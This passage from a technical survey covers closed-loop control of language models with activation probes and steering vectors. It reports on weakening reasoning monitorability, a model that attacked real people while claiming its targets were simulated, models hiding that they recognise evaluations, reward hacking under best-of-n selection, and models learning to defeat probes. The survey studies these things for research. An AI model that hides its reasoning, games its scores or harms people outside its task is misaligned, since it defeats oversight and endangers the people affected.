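where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the group averages, $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within the groups, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A large $\lambda$ gives the mean difference, while a small one corrects for the variation within groups, like the probe in the example. To compare directions fairly, they chose each steering strength so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

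For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact best steering direction was less consistent. For sentiment, a direction partway along the range was 27 to 56% more effective than the mean difference, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used the same kind of text. These results cover only directions from this formula, and a probe trained by other means may give a different direction.

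In the looped-model study, even the mean difference failed. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction that would make Ouro-RLTT answer correctly more often, including the probe's weights, the difference between the average states of successful and unsuccessful answers, the gradient of a probe's score, and three trained adapters. The pushes changed the output, but none produced a consistent gain on held-out questions. One adapter, trained by reinforcement learning, raised the reward during training but did no better than a random direction of equal size on 12 new tasks. The tests were small, and the directions came from older probes, not from the one that scored 0.758. Still, the results suggest that adding a single vector may not be enough to make a model reason correctly.

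A signal like this can still help decide whether to accept or discard an answer. When Kirin had the model answer only the 70% of logic questions that a probe on the reasoning scored highest, 92.6% of those answers were correct, compared with 88.4% when the ranking used surface features such as length and token confidence. But surface features did about as well as the probe for choosing among four finished answers.

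### When the probe registers the push

Using separate vectors for probing and steering leaves another problem in place. Let $w$ be the probe's weights and $v$ the steering vector. After steering with strength $\alpha$, a probe at the same layer reads

$$w^\top(h + \alpha v) = w^\top h + \alpha\, w^\top v$$

If $w$ and $v$ are the same unit vector, adding $\alpha v$ raises the reading by exactly $\alpha$, even if the model goes on to write the same text. A controller with a reading of 0.2 and a setpoint of 1 can then remove its whole error by adding $0.8v$. In the formality example the two vectors differ, but adding $\alpha(1, 0)$ still raises the score of the probe $(1, -0.8)$ by $\alpha$.

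Moving the probe to a later layer helps only partly, because the effect of steering carries forward to later layers. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes a case in which steering at a single layer with a probe's weights did not change the model's behavior. Probes showed a clear effect at the steered layer, but it disappeared within a few layers. Steering over a range of layers made the effect last to the output. A feedback loop that relied on the probe at the steered layer would have registered success in both cases.

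One remedy is to place the probe below the steered layer. In a standard model, activations there depend only on the text so far, so steering can affect them only through the tokens it helped select. This delays the feedback by at least one token. Another is to subtract the known amount $\alpha\,w^\top v$ from the probe's reading.

Subtraction removes the direct effect of steering, but the steered activations may still be unlike any the probe was trained on. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) applied random steering inside Llama 3.1 8B while holding vector length constant, then trained linear probes to tell steered from unsteered activations. The probes were very accurate, though less so in the last few layers. For the study's main intervention, which steers along a harmfulness direction to make the model less harmful, probe accuracy rose steadily with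 steering strength. A probe trained on ordinary activations therefore has to work on recognizably different ones, and the difference grows as the controller steers harder. These results do not show that the model itself detects the steering.

Comparing steered with unsteered activations can help predict the result of steering. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) presents SteerBoost, which makes this prediction from the differences between the two across several tokens and layers. SteerBoost outperformed a probe on a single steered activation, and the gap was considerably wider on concepts that neither had trained on. Each reading takes more computation because both sets of activations are needed.

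### Observer error inside a working loop

Measuring how much a bad observer harms control requires knowing the true state, which is impossible for honesty or politeness. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) therefore built a toy model in which the true state is known exactly. The training text came from two independent hidden Markov models, which switch randomly between hidden states and emit tokens with probabilities that depend on the current state. After every token, Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of each hidden state.

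Erramilli trained a small transformer on this text until its predictions were as good as the process allows. The target was the log-odds of the first process's hidden state, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of its two states. The log-odds for the second process served as a nuisance state, which the controller should leave unchanged. A linear probe on the transformer's activations recovered the target with an $R^2$ of about 0.99.

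The first experiment changed only the observer and kept the transformer, controller, actuator and setpoint fixed. The ten observers included the exact answer, the probe, noisy and coarse versions, and one that used only the latest token instead of the whole history. Observers with larger errors generally produced larger control errors (Spearman rank correlation 0.95), which shows that the loop did not average out observer error. Erramilli presents this as a sanity check, and it is no more than that, because it tested only ten observers in one toy model and several of them were deliberately degraded.

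The linear probe sometimes gave slightly lower control error than the exact answer from Bayes' rule, even though the exact answer is more accurate. Erramilli explains that the controller edits the state as the transformer represents it, and the probe can match that representation more closely than the exact answer can. A designer who picks an observer by its accuracy against outside labels could therefore end up with worse control.

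A second experiment deliberately mixed the two processes. The observer estimated the target plus half the nuisance state, and the actuator pushed along a similarly mixed direction. Mean squared error on the target fell from 25.02 without control to 4.81, close to the 3.56 achieved with a clean observer and direction, but movement of the nuisance state rose from 0.037 to 0.079. Anyone measuring only the target would have missed this side effect. Because Erramilli changed the observer and the actuator together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

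*ObserverBench*, the follow-up, breaks the final error into parts. Suppose the controller repeatedly edits an activation along one direction, in proportion to the error that the observer reports. Let $r_0$ be the reported error at the start, $r_T$ the reported error after $T$ steps and $e_T$ the true error at that point. If the observer and the target are both linear, then

$$e_T = r_T - m_0 - \rho\,(r_0 - r_T)$$

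The first term is the remaining error recorded in the loop's logs. Each step multiplies it by a constant factor $p$. The second term, $m_0$, is how far the true value exceeds the reading before any steering, as in the hand-worked example of a biased probe. The third contains $\rho$, the relative mismatch between how far the target and the reading move per unit of steering.

Suppose the reading and the behavior both start at 0 and the setpoint is 1. Each unit of steering raises the reading by 1 but the behavior by only 0.6, so $\rho$ is −0.4. With a gain of 0.35, $p$ is 0.65, and after ten steps the logged error is 0.01 while the true error is 0.41. If steering moves the reading but not the behavior, $\rho$ is −1 and the true error stays at 1. Whether the reported error shrinks to zero depends only on the observer's response, so a loop can be stable by its own measurements without bringing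 the behavior any closer to the setpoint.

Erramilli checked the formula on 12 small two-block transformers trained on sequences with two yes-or-no features. Although transformers are not linear, the predicted error correlated at 0.952 with the actual final error and had the right sign in 96% of conditions. After a simple calibration on the other 11 models, the formula's prediction for each model was off by 0.063 on average, compared with 0.302 for a prediction from the starting bias alone. When the target depended on both features being present together, an observer and edit direction that included this combination cut the tracking error by 29%. These results support using the formula as a diagnostic tool, but they do not show that it holds for a large model over hundreds of tokens.

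### Selecting for the score's mistakes

An answer can score highly because it is good or because the score overrates it. The harder a method selects for high scores, the more of the answers it selects are overrated. This effect is easiest to see in best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers from a model and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

Suppose a reward model's scores are percentiles, so that an answer at 0.8 scores higher than 80% of the language model's ordinary answers. Suppose also that true quality equals the score, except that the top 1% of answers are worthless and exploit a flaw in the scoring. If the system samples $n$ answers independently and keeps the one with the highest score, the average true quality of that answer is $\frac{n}{n+1}\,0.99^{\,n+1}$.

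| Answers sampled | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The score keeps rising as more samples are drawn, but quality peaks at about ten samples. If the flawed region covered the top tenth of answers, quality would peak at three.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that the curve of expected true reward against $n$ has at most one turning point. Depending on how the score errs, true reward rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls from the start. With scores as percentiles $u$ and true reward $r_t(u)$, the turning point $n^\dagger$ satisfies

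$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,\bigl(1 + n^\dagger \ln u\bigr)\,u^{\,n^\dagger-1}\,du = 0$$

Raising $n$ makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely, so the bracket is positive for high percentiles and negative for low ones. At the turning point, the gain from one change exactly cancels the loss from the other.

Khalaf and colleagues used an established reward model as a stand-in for the truth and trained much smaller reward models to imitate it, in some runs with 25% label noise. Each small model then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. In others, selecting by the small model's score lowered true reward from the start, so it was best not to select at all. They also ran an artificial test in which the score was wrong only for the top 5% of answers. There, from around 50 samples, a softer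 rule that chooses at random but favors high scores gave about 10% more true reward than picking the top-scoring answer. They needed true scores for a calibration set to tune that rule.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect score does not always produce the rise and fall. If a score is too high by the same amount everywhere, it still ranks answers correctly, so best-of-$n$ selection works as well as with the true reward. The same constant error ruins a loop with a setpoint, as the biased probe in the hand-worked example showed. Evidence that a score is good for ranking therefore does not show that it is good for control. The paper also reports a case from Wahi (2026) in which a measure of how well explanations matched the expected ones rose from 23.1% to 80.0% after a prompt change. The new prompt had led the model to mimic the expected wording,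 and its precision at finding defects did not improve.

Adding a safety score does not necessarily solve the problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) examines selecting the answer with the highest reward score from those that pass a safety check based on a separate score. Some unsafe answers pass the check by mistake. If the reward score also overrates those answers, sampling more answers makes it more likely that one of them is selected.

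Steering toward a setpoint also selects text by its score, though less visibly. In the invented example, a setpoint at the 99th percentile targets the region where the score fails, while one at the 90th avoids most of it. Steering may even be riskier than sampling, because it can produce text that the unsteered model would almost never write and that the reward model has therefore never scored.

### Signals that depend on what the model writes

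Written reasoning is useful to a monitor only if the model needs to write down the steps that matter, and that need is shrinking. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that in AISI's tests of unreleased models, many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

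Recent models are also better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

Asking the model directly also has problems. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had no part in its test. In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. A feedback loop that used this answer as its signal would not have controlled the behavior, even though the answer was correct.

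A signal can also look better in testing than in use if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI results for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. Readings of internal activations can reveal some of the awareness a model doesn't disclose. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) discusses an audit of Mythos 5.2 in which an investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed transcripts and a judge scored the findings. In 43% of transcripts, the readings linked awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36% for three other recent models. cheema objects that Anthropic's report gives little indication of how much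 the awareness changed behavior, or in which direction.

Kirin adds a general warning about probes that holds for any monitor: a model trained against one can learn to defeat it.

### A second measure outside the loop

The mismatches $m_0$ and $\rho$ do not appear in the loop's own logs, so finding them requires a second measurement of the same behavior, which should fail for different reasons than the loop's signal. If the loop uses an activation probe, human ratings of the text or a classifier trained on separate data are good choices. If the loop's signal and the second measurement each miss 10% of bad answers and their errors are independent, both miss only 1% of them. Two probes trained on the same labels may share most of their errors, so the second may add little.

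The second measure can be slow and expensive because the controller doesn't wait for it. If the failure rate is near 10%, rating 400 randomly chosen answers estimates it with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. To estimate $\rho$, a designer can run the model at several fixed steering strengths and rate the outputs. If the probe reading rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1 while the ratings rise from 0 to 0.3 to 0.6, the behavior responds only 60% as much as the probe does.

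The second measure becomes less reliable when it is used repeatedly to choose between controllers. If a team builds twenty controllers and keeps the one with the best human ratings, some of that controller's lead will be luck or quirks of the raters. The final comparison therefore needs prompts and ratings that nobody used to choose the controller.

### A checklist for accepting a signal

1. Define the behavior and choose the second measure before training a probe. Otherwise the probe's successes tend to shape the definition.
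2. Keep all answers to the same prompt on one side of the split between training and test data. Then test on new topics, new phrasings and negations.
3. Compare the signal with answer length, token confidence and a classifier that reads only the text. If it does no better than these, use the cheapest.
4. Check that it ranks a good answer above a bad one to the same prompt.
5. Compare its values, as well as its rankings, with the second measure, both without steering and at every strength the controller may use.
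6. Calculate $w^\top v$. If it is not close to zero, move the probe below the steered layer or subtract the push from the reading.
7. Steer with random vectors of the same length. If the reading moves and the text does not, the probe is unreliable on steered activations.
8. Count the tokens that pass between a change in the text and a change in the signal, and choose the gain for that delay.
9. Track at least one property that should stay the same, such as factual accuracy or fluency.
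10. Raise the setpoint in steps and stop where the second measure peaks, even if the signal could go higher.
11. Never feed the second measure to the controller, and repeat the ratings whenever the model, the steering vector or the mix of prompts changes.

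## Measuring what an intervention can change

In the hand-worked loop, one unit of steering always added 0.5 to the behavior. In a real model, the effect depends on the strength already applied, the prompt and how much of the answer has been generated, and it can be negative. A designer therefore has to measure what the actuator does at fixed settings before connecting it to a controller.

### The strength-response curve

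The basic experiment is a sweep, in which the designer runs the same prompts at a series of fixed intervention strengths, starting from zero, and scores the outputs for the target behavior, fluency and performance on unrelated tasks. The target score should come from a measure that the feedback loop does not use. The results may show up to four regions.

| Region | Target behavior | Fluency and general ability | Effect on a feedback loop |
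|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone | Barely moves | Barely move | The correction grows without result, then may overshoot |
| Roughly linear range | Rises in step with strength | Fall slowly | One gain suits the whole range |
| Saturation | Levels off | Fall faster | The error persists and an integral winds up |
| Collapse | Becomes hard to find in broken text | Fail | Each increase makes the text worse |

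Later layers can damp small changes to activations, creating a dead zone in which steering barely affects the output. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes rotating activations slightly at layer 2 and measuring the change at the second-to-last layer. Small perturbations to ordinary activations have little effect, a pattern researchers call activation plateaus. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports that moving gradually from one prompt's activation to another's hardly changed the output within a region but changed it sharply at the region's boundary. The boundaries were sharper in larger models and after longer training. Both studies intervened in early layers, and plateaus are more pronounced when more layers follow, so steering at a middle layer may have a smaller dead zone.

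Some dead zones appear only because the effect of steering is measured by counting sampled answers. If steering raises a word's next-token probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, a few dozen answers will probably show no change, even though the probability has risen tenfold.

Coherence can collapse quickly as steering strength increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B toward misaligned answers on 313 harmful requests. At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent, but only one was misaligned by the study's criterion. At strength 3, 63 answers were coherent, and at strength 5, only four were. Any useful range in this setup probably lies between 1 and 3, where a coarse sweep would have few points.

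The curve can also have a different shape for each behavior. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested five traits of an agent. Autonomy and deference rose with steering strength until they abruptly collapsed. Eagerness to use tools first got worse, then settled into a new pattern at high strength. For persistence and risk calibration, steering only suppressed the agent's usual action, asking the user, without replacing it with another. The paper concludes that coherence depends on the steering vector's direction as well as its size, but its main comparison doesn't separate the two. At a multiplier of 3, the deference vector caused collapse and the autonomy vector didn't, but the deference vector was also almost three times as long.

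Sometimes a sweep finds no useful range. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), stronger steering changed more answers to reasoning problems, but some became right and others wrong. That sweep had only 16 problems per setting, too few to rule out a small benefit. Tests on 256 problems showed no common pattern of improved reasoning either. Kirin also failed to find a vector that makes a model answer correctly.

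Steering strengths aren't comparable across layers or token positions. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) used the same grid of coefficients at two layers of a 2-billion-parameter model. The method scaled each coefficient by the typical activation length, which was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficients made the intervention 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and the text collapsed. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) looked for the largest steering factor that didn't corrupt the text. In a Llama model, it was 3 when steering all tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens, and 80 for either the last prompt token or the output tokens.

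### A theory of steering strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* derives parts of this curve for a simplified model. Each token belongs to one concept, and each training context contains tokens from a single concept. A token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of any other concept. The model has a freely chosen vector for each context, multiplies it by a matrix to get token scores, and has learned the training probabilities perfectly. The steering vector is the mean vector of $q$ contexts that have the target concept minus the mean vector of $q$ contexts that don't.

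In a perfectly trained model, token scores equal log probabilities up to a constant. Adding $\alpha v$ to the context vector therefore adds $\alpha M(z)$ to the score of token $z$, again up to a constant, where

$$M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\left[\sum_{i \in P}\log p(z \mid c_i) - \sum_{i \in N}\log p(z \mid c_i)\right]$$

Here $P$ is the set of contexts with the concept and $N$ the set without it. $M(z)$ is large for tokens that are much more common in target contexts. The steered probability is then

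$$p_\alpha(z \mid c) = \frac{p(z \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z' \mid c)\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Suppose the next word can be "ecstatic" ($M = 2$), "happy" ($M = 1$) or "fine" ($M = 0$), and that "ecstatic" and "happy" express joy.

| Strength | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "fine" | Joy in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
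| 3 | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With increasing strength, the probability of "happy" rises, then falls as "ecstatic" replaces it. The paper proves that every token's probability rises and then falls in this way, except for tokens with the highest or lowest $M$. It also proves that the target concept's total probability keeps rising along an S-shaped curve. A measure of joy alone would therefore give the best score to the highest strength, at which the model writes "ecstatic" almost every time.

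The paper's measure of general performance is cross-entropy, the average penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next. For small $\alpha$, steering raises it by

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathrm{Var}_j\bigl(M(Z)\bigr)$$

where $\pi_j$ is how often context $j$ occurs and the variance is over the tokens likely to follow it. There is no term in $\alpha$ alone because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum, so a small step in either direction costs little. Doubling a small strength quadruples the cost but only about doubles the shift in behavior. The loss is an average over training-like text, and steering can still improve answers to the prompts that need it.

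Very strong steering removes the prompt's effect on the output. Transformers normalize activations, rescaling them to a standard size before later parts of the network use them. Once $\alpha v$ is much larger than everything else, the normalized activation is nearly the same for every prompt. If steering applies at every position, the final scores approach $\mathrm{LN}(v)W^\top$, where LN is the normalization and $W$ is the matrix that turns activations into token scores. Cross-entropy then stops rising because this limit does not depend on the prompt.

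Tests on 11 real models and 12 concepts mostly confirmed these shapes. A judge model checked 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength, and the share showing the concept usually followed an S-curve. Some curves deviated because punctuation became the most likely token. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength and flat at large strengths. *Why Steering Works* (2026) also assumes that general usefulness decays as steering moves activations away from their normal range. Its model fits measured curves closely, with $R^2$ typically above 0.97, but a close fit to a smoothly falling curve is only weak evidence for that explanation. Neither result covers how an early steered token changes the rest of a long answer.

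### Why the response differs between prompts

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a simple rule for two competing concepts. Steering adds to the log-odds that the prompt already supplies:

$$\log\frac{p_m}{1-p_m} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + a\,m$$

Here $p_0$ is the target's probability without steering, $p_m$ is its probability at strength $m$, and $a$ is a constant. With $a = 1$, a strength of 4 raises the target's probability from 2% to 50% on one prompt and from 50% to 98% on another. On a third prompt, where the probability starts at 98%, it barely changes.

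The slope of this curve is $a\,p(1-p)$, so the response is about 13 times larger at 50% than at 2%. A gain that works well for a rare behavior could make the loop unstable once the behavior becomes common. If the rule holds, a controller that works with log-odds instead of probabilities avoids the problem, because the response in log-odds is the same at every probability.

The rule doesn't explain why steering often moves behavior opposite to the intended direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) built vectors from several types of prompt. All of them moved the average in the intended direction, but 29 to 43% of samples moved the other way. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found many datasets in which almost half the inputs moved the wrong way. The way the test questions presented the positive option explained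 much of the variation, even though the training examples were balanced to prevent such a bias.

A response with the wrong sign does more damage under feedback control than under a fixed correction. If the response in the hand-worked example is −0.5 instead of 0.5, a fixed correction of 0.4 settles at $x = -1$. Proportional control at $K = 2$ sends $x$ to −1, then −2.8, then −6.0, because each correction enlarges the error. Only the actuator's limit stops the growth. A sweep should therefore report the share of prompts for which the behavior moves the wrong way at each strength, along with the average response.

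Some signs that steering may fail can be measured beforehand. The 2025 study found that vectors are more reliable when the activation differences between paired training examples point in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that such vectors also stabilize with fewer examples. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) examines whether a layer represents the concept in a form that the output matrix can read directly. Some layers contained the concept in a different form, and steering had no effect there. It worked only at later layers, such as layer 22 of a Gemma model.

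### How models counteract steering

Part of an intervention's effect may disappear within the forward pass. When researchers delete a component of a model, later components often make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported it between attention layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that it is incomplete, varies between prompts and sometimes overcorrects.

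Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation: the later components were already working against the deleted one. They studied four models that judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers scaled the signal in these neurons by a dose $\lambda$, where 1 is normal, 0 removes the signal and −1 swaps it for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the verdict:

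$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

If $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 0.5 and $\gamma_r$ is −2, the unit contributes −1.5 in the normal model and 0.5 when the signal is removed. Researchers running a deletion study would measure a rise of 2 and call it repair, even though the unit followed the same rule throughout. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to the results at three doses also predicted the results at doses in between.

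For a controller, these units act like built-in disturbance rejection, although no feedback is involved, since later layers can't change earlier ones in the same pass. If an intervention would raise a behavior by 1 and the opposing units cancel 0.3 of that, a sweep measures a response of 0.7, and a slightly higher gain makes up the difference. The evidence comes from one-word verdicts, and the response is linear only for doses between −1 and 1.

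A model's self-correction during an answer is harder to offset. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models toward topics unrelated to the question. When Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability while steered toward body positions, it first wrote about standing and sitting. It then said it had made a mistake and started again, and a judge's score rose from 0 to 75 out of 100 even though the steering continued. Llama restarted successfully in 3.8% of 4,877 answers, compared with less than 1% for each of the four smaller models. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering. The count includes only announced restarts, so it misses any recoveries that a model did not announce.

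Off-topic text alone can trigger a restart. When the researchers gave the unsteered model the beginning of a steered answer, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% under steering. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% under steering. After a steered model restarted, its own corrected text kept the answer on topic better than ordinary on-topic text of the same length. The relevance scores were 54.5 with the corrected text, 30.4 with the ordinary text, and 8.7 with neither.

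Here the model's tendency to return to the question acts as a second feedback loop that rejects the steering vector as a disturbance. If the designer's controller responds to each recovery by steering harder, the two loops oppose each other. Recoveries were most common at intermediate strengths, just below the level at which the first attempt averaged 30 points. Telling the model to get back on track if it noticed itself drifting raised the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 31.7%. A sweep should therefore use the system prompt planned for deployment and answers long enough for a recovery to happen. McKenzie and colleagues tested only steering toward irrelevant topics, so it is unknown whether models also recover from steering toward refusal or honesty.

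### Early and late interventions

Steering only the start of a response can be enough to control the rest. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last prompt token, or five tokens starting there. Across four models and five tasks, this often gave much of the control that steering every token gives, while preserving more of the models' general ability. In one example, the model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. Early steering also affected the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning. In the hand-worked loop, the behavior fades by 20% at each token, but a refusal hardly fades once the opening words commit the answer to it.

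Strength can partly replace duration. Zhu and Zhu compare steering a set of positions $S$ at strength $\lambda$ with steering one position $j$ at strength

$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight that a later token gives to position $i$. If four positions have equal weights, one position needs four times the strength. On OLMo 3 7B, this rule gave the closest match, among the strengths tested, between the attention outputs of single-token steering and of steering 128 tokens. The rule does not predict which strength controls behavior best. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), which steers a random share of tokens, also found that a modest increase in strength makes up for steering fewer of them. A fair comparison between feedback and a fixed correction therefore has to count how many tokens each one steers, as well as how hard.

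Interventions that start late tend to do less. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B at a single step to make it reason before answering math problems. Steering one feature lost most of its effect when applied after the first step, while steering ten features lost its effect gradually as it was applied later. Some unsteered answers were only about three tokens long, which left few steps at which steering could change them.

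Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured how the effect of an intervention declines during long reasoning. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, reasoned about each move in a grid world. The researchers cut the reasoning at 240 points, added a sentence claiming that the agent's second choice was correct, and forced an immediate answer. The sentence tended to have less effect later in the reasoning, with a correlation of −0.436 between effect and progress across the 201 cases in the main analysis. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

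The sentence also worked less well when the agent was already confident. Confidence grows as reasoning proceeds, so position in the text is not the only cause.

| Probability of the agent's eventual move before the sentence | Cases in which the agent switched to the suggested move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

After controlling for position, the correlation between confidence and the sentence's effect fell from −0.421 to −0.175. Text still had a fairly strong effect even at high confidence. Activation edits near the end of the reasoning had much weaker effects. Adding a vector for a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random vector of equal length. Copying the entire state of the last 12 tokens from another decision produced that decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

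The effect of repeated steering doesn't necessarily fade. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models at every paragraph break to reduce expressions of doubt, and on 120 math questions the effect was as strong at the end of the answers as at the start. To isolate how steering changed the model's stored states, the study reran 789 answers with the same tokens, with and without steering. The changes to the stored states had very little influence on later tokens, so in this case the lasting effect probably came from the altered text and the repeated steering.

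An actuator may have the most effect at the first token, before the observer has any text to evaluate, and the least late in the answer, when the evidence of a problem is clearest. A designer should therefore test different starting points as well as strengths, and set the gain from the effect measured at the stage where the loop will act.

### Working ranges of four actuators

Vector addition applies the same push whatever the activation's current reading. Projection methods adjust the push to the reading. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested two of them. For a reading $\rho$ below a boundary $m$, one method moves the reading to a fixed target $s$, and the other mirrors it across the boundary:

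$$\rho' = s \qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho' = \rho + 2\alpha(m-\rho)$$

Readings at or above the boundary stay as they are. With a boundary of 0, a target of 2, $\alpha = 1$ for mirroring and a fixed push of 2, the methods produce these readings:

| Original reading | After vector addition | After projection to the target | After mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 1.9 | 2 | 0.1 |
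| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Addition pushes the reading of the token that was already fine to 3, possibly outside the normal range. Projection leaves that token alone, but a tiny difference in the reading at the boundary makes its push jump between 0 and 2. Mirroring has no such jump because its push shrinks as the reading approaches the boundary.

Herbster and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B system prompts that told it to lie, then steered it toward honesty. At their best settings, addition, projection and mirroring all reached honesty scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100, with coherence of about 87 to 89. Even at these settings, addition lowered all three benchmarks of general ability, and its performance dropped sharply with small changes in layer or strength. Projection and mirroring worked over a wider range of settings and caused less repetition in long conversations. Projection still reduced ability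 during honesty steering on Llama, because ordinary text often scored below the honesty boundary and was steered unnecessarily.

Token reweighting changes the next-token probabilities directly. Raising a token from 0.1% to 50% requires multiplying its odds by 999, which means adding 6.9 to its score. Filters can choose only among the candidates they examine. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) controls how often its filter intervenes by mistake and leaves many answers identical to the unsteered ones. How often the filter needs a fallback depends on the number of candidate tokens and the chosen intervention level.

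Regeneration preserves the model's ordinary fluency, but it can only produce answers the model already gives occasionally. If 30% of independent attempts are acceptable, five attempts have an 83% chance of including at least one acceptable answer. If only 1% are acceptable, that chance falls to 5%, and raising it to 95% takes about 300 attempts.

| Actuator | What the designer increases | What limits it |
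|---|---|---|
| Vector addition | Strength | Loss of fluency, then of the prompt's influence |
| Projection | Target value | Targets outside the normal range; boundaries that catch ordinary text |
| Token reweighting | Score bonus or strictness of the filter | No suitable token among the candidates |
| Regeneration | Number of attempts | Acceptable answers that are too rare; time |

### Setting the maximum strength

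*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* suggests finding the largest steering strength before the output clearly degenerates, then searching below it for the strength that gives the best behavior while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. The procedure below adds checks for the problems described above.

1. Fix the layer, the token positions and the system prompt. Express strength relative to the typical activation length or to the distance between the two classes of training examples.
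2. Run a coarse sweep from zero until the text clearly collapses. Include a random vector of the same length to separate the effect of the direction from general disruption.
3. Set the quality budget before looking at the target scores. Herbster and colleagues required at least 90% of the coherence of well-behaved, unsteered answers. Zhu and Zhu required 80% of the unsteered model's general ability.
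4. Search for the strength at which quality reaches the budget. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) halves the interval between 0 and 10 until it is narrower than 0.01, which takes about ten evaluations. This works only if quality falls steadily with strength, so check the coarse sweep for dips and recoveries first.
5. Repeat the measurement on long answers, at early and late starting points, and on separate groups of prompts. Use the lowest limit found, or a different limit for each group that the system can identify reliably.
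6. Below the limit, find the strength at which the target behavior stops rising or too many prompts move the wrong way. If it is lower than the quality limit, make it the maximum.
7. Measure the slope at several strengths up to the maximum, and choose a gain that is stable at the steepest one.

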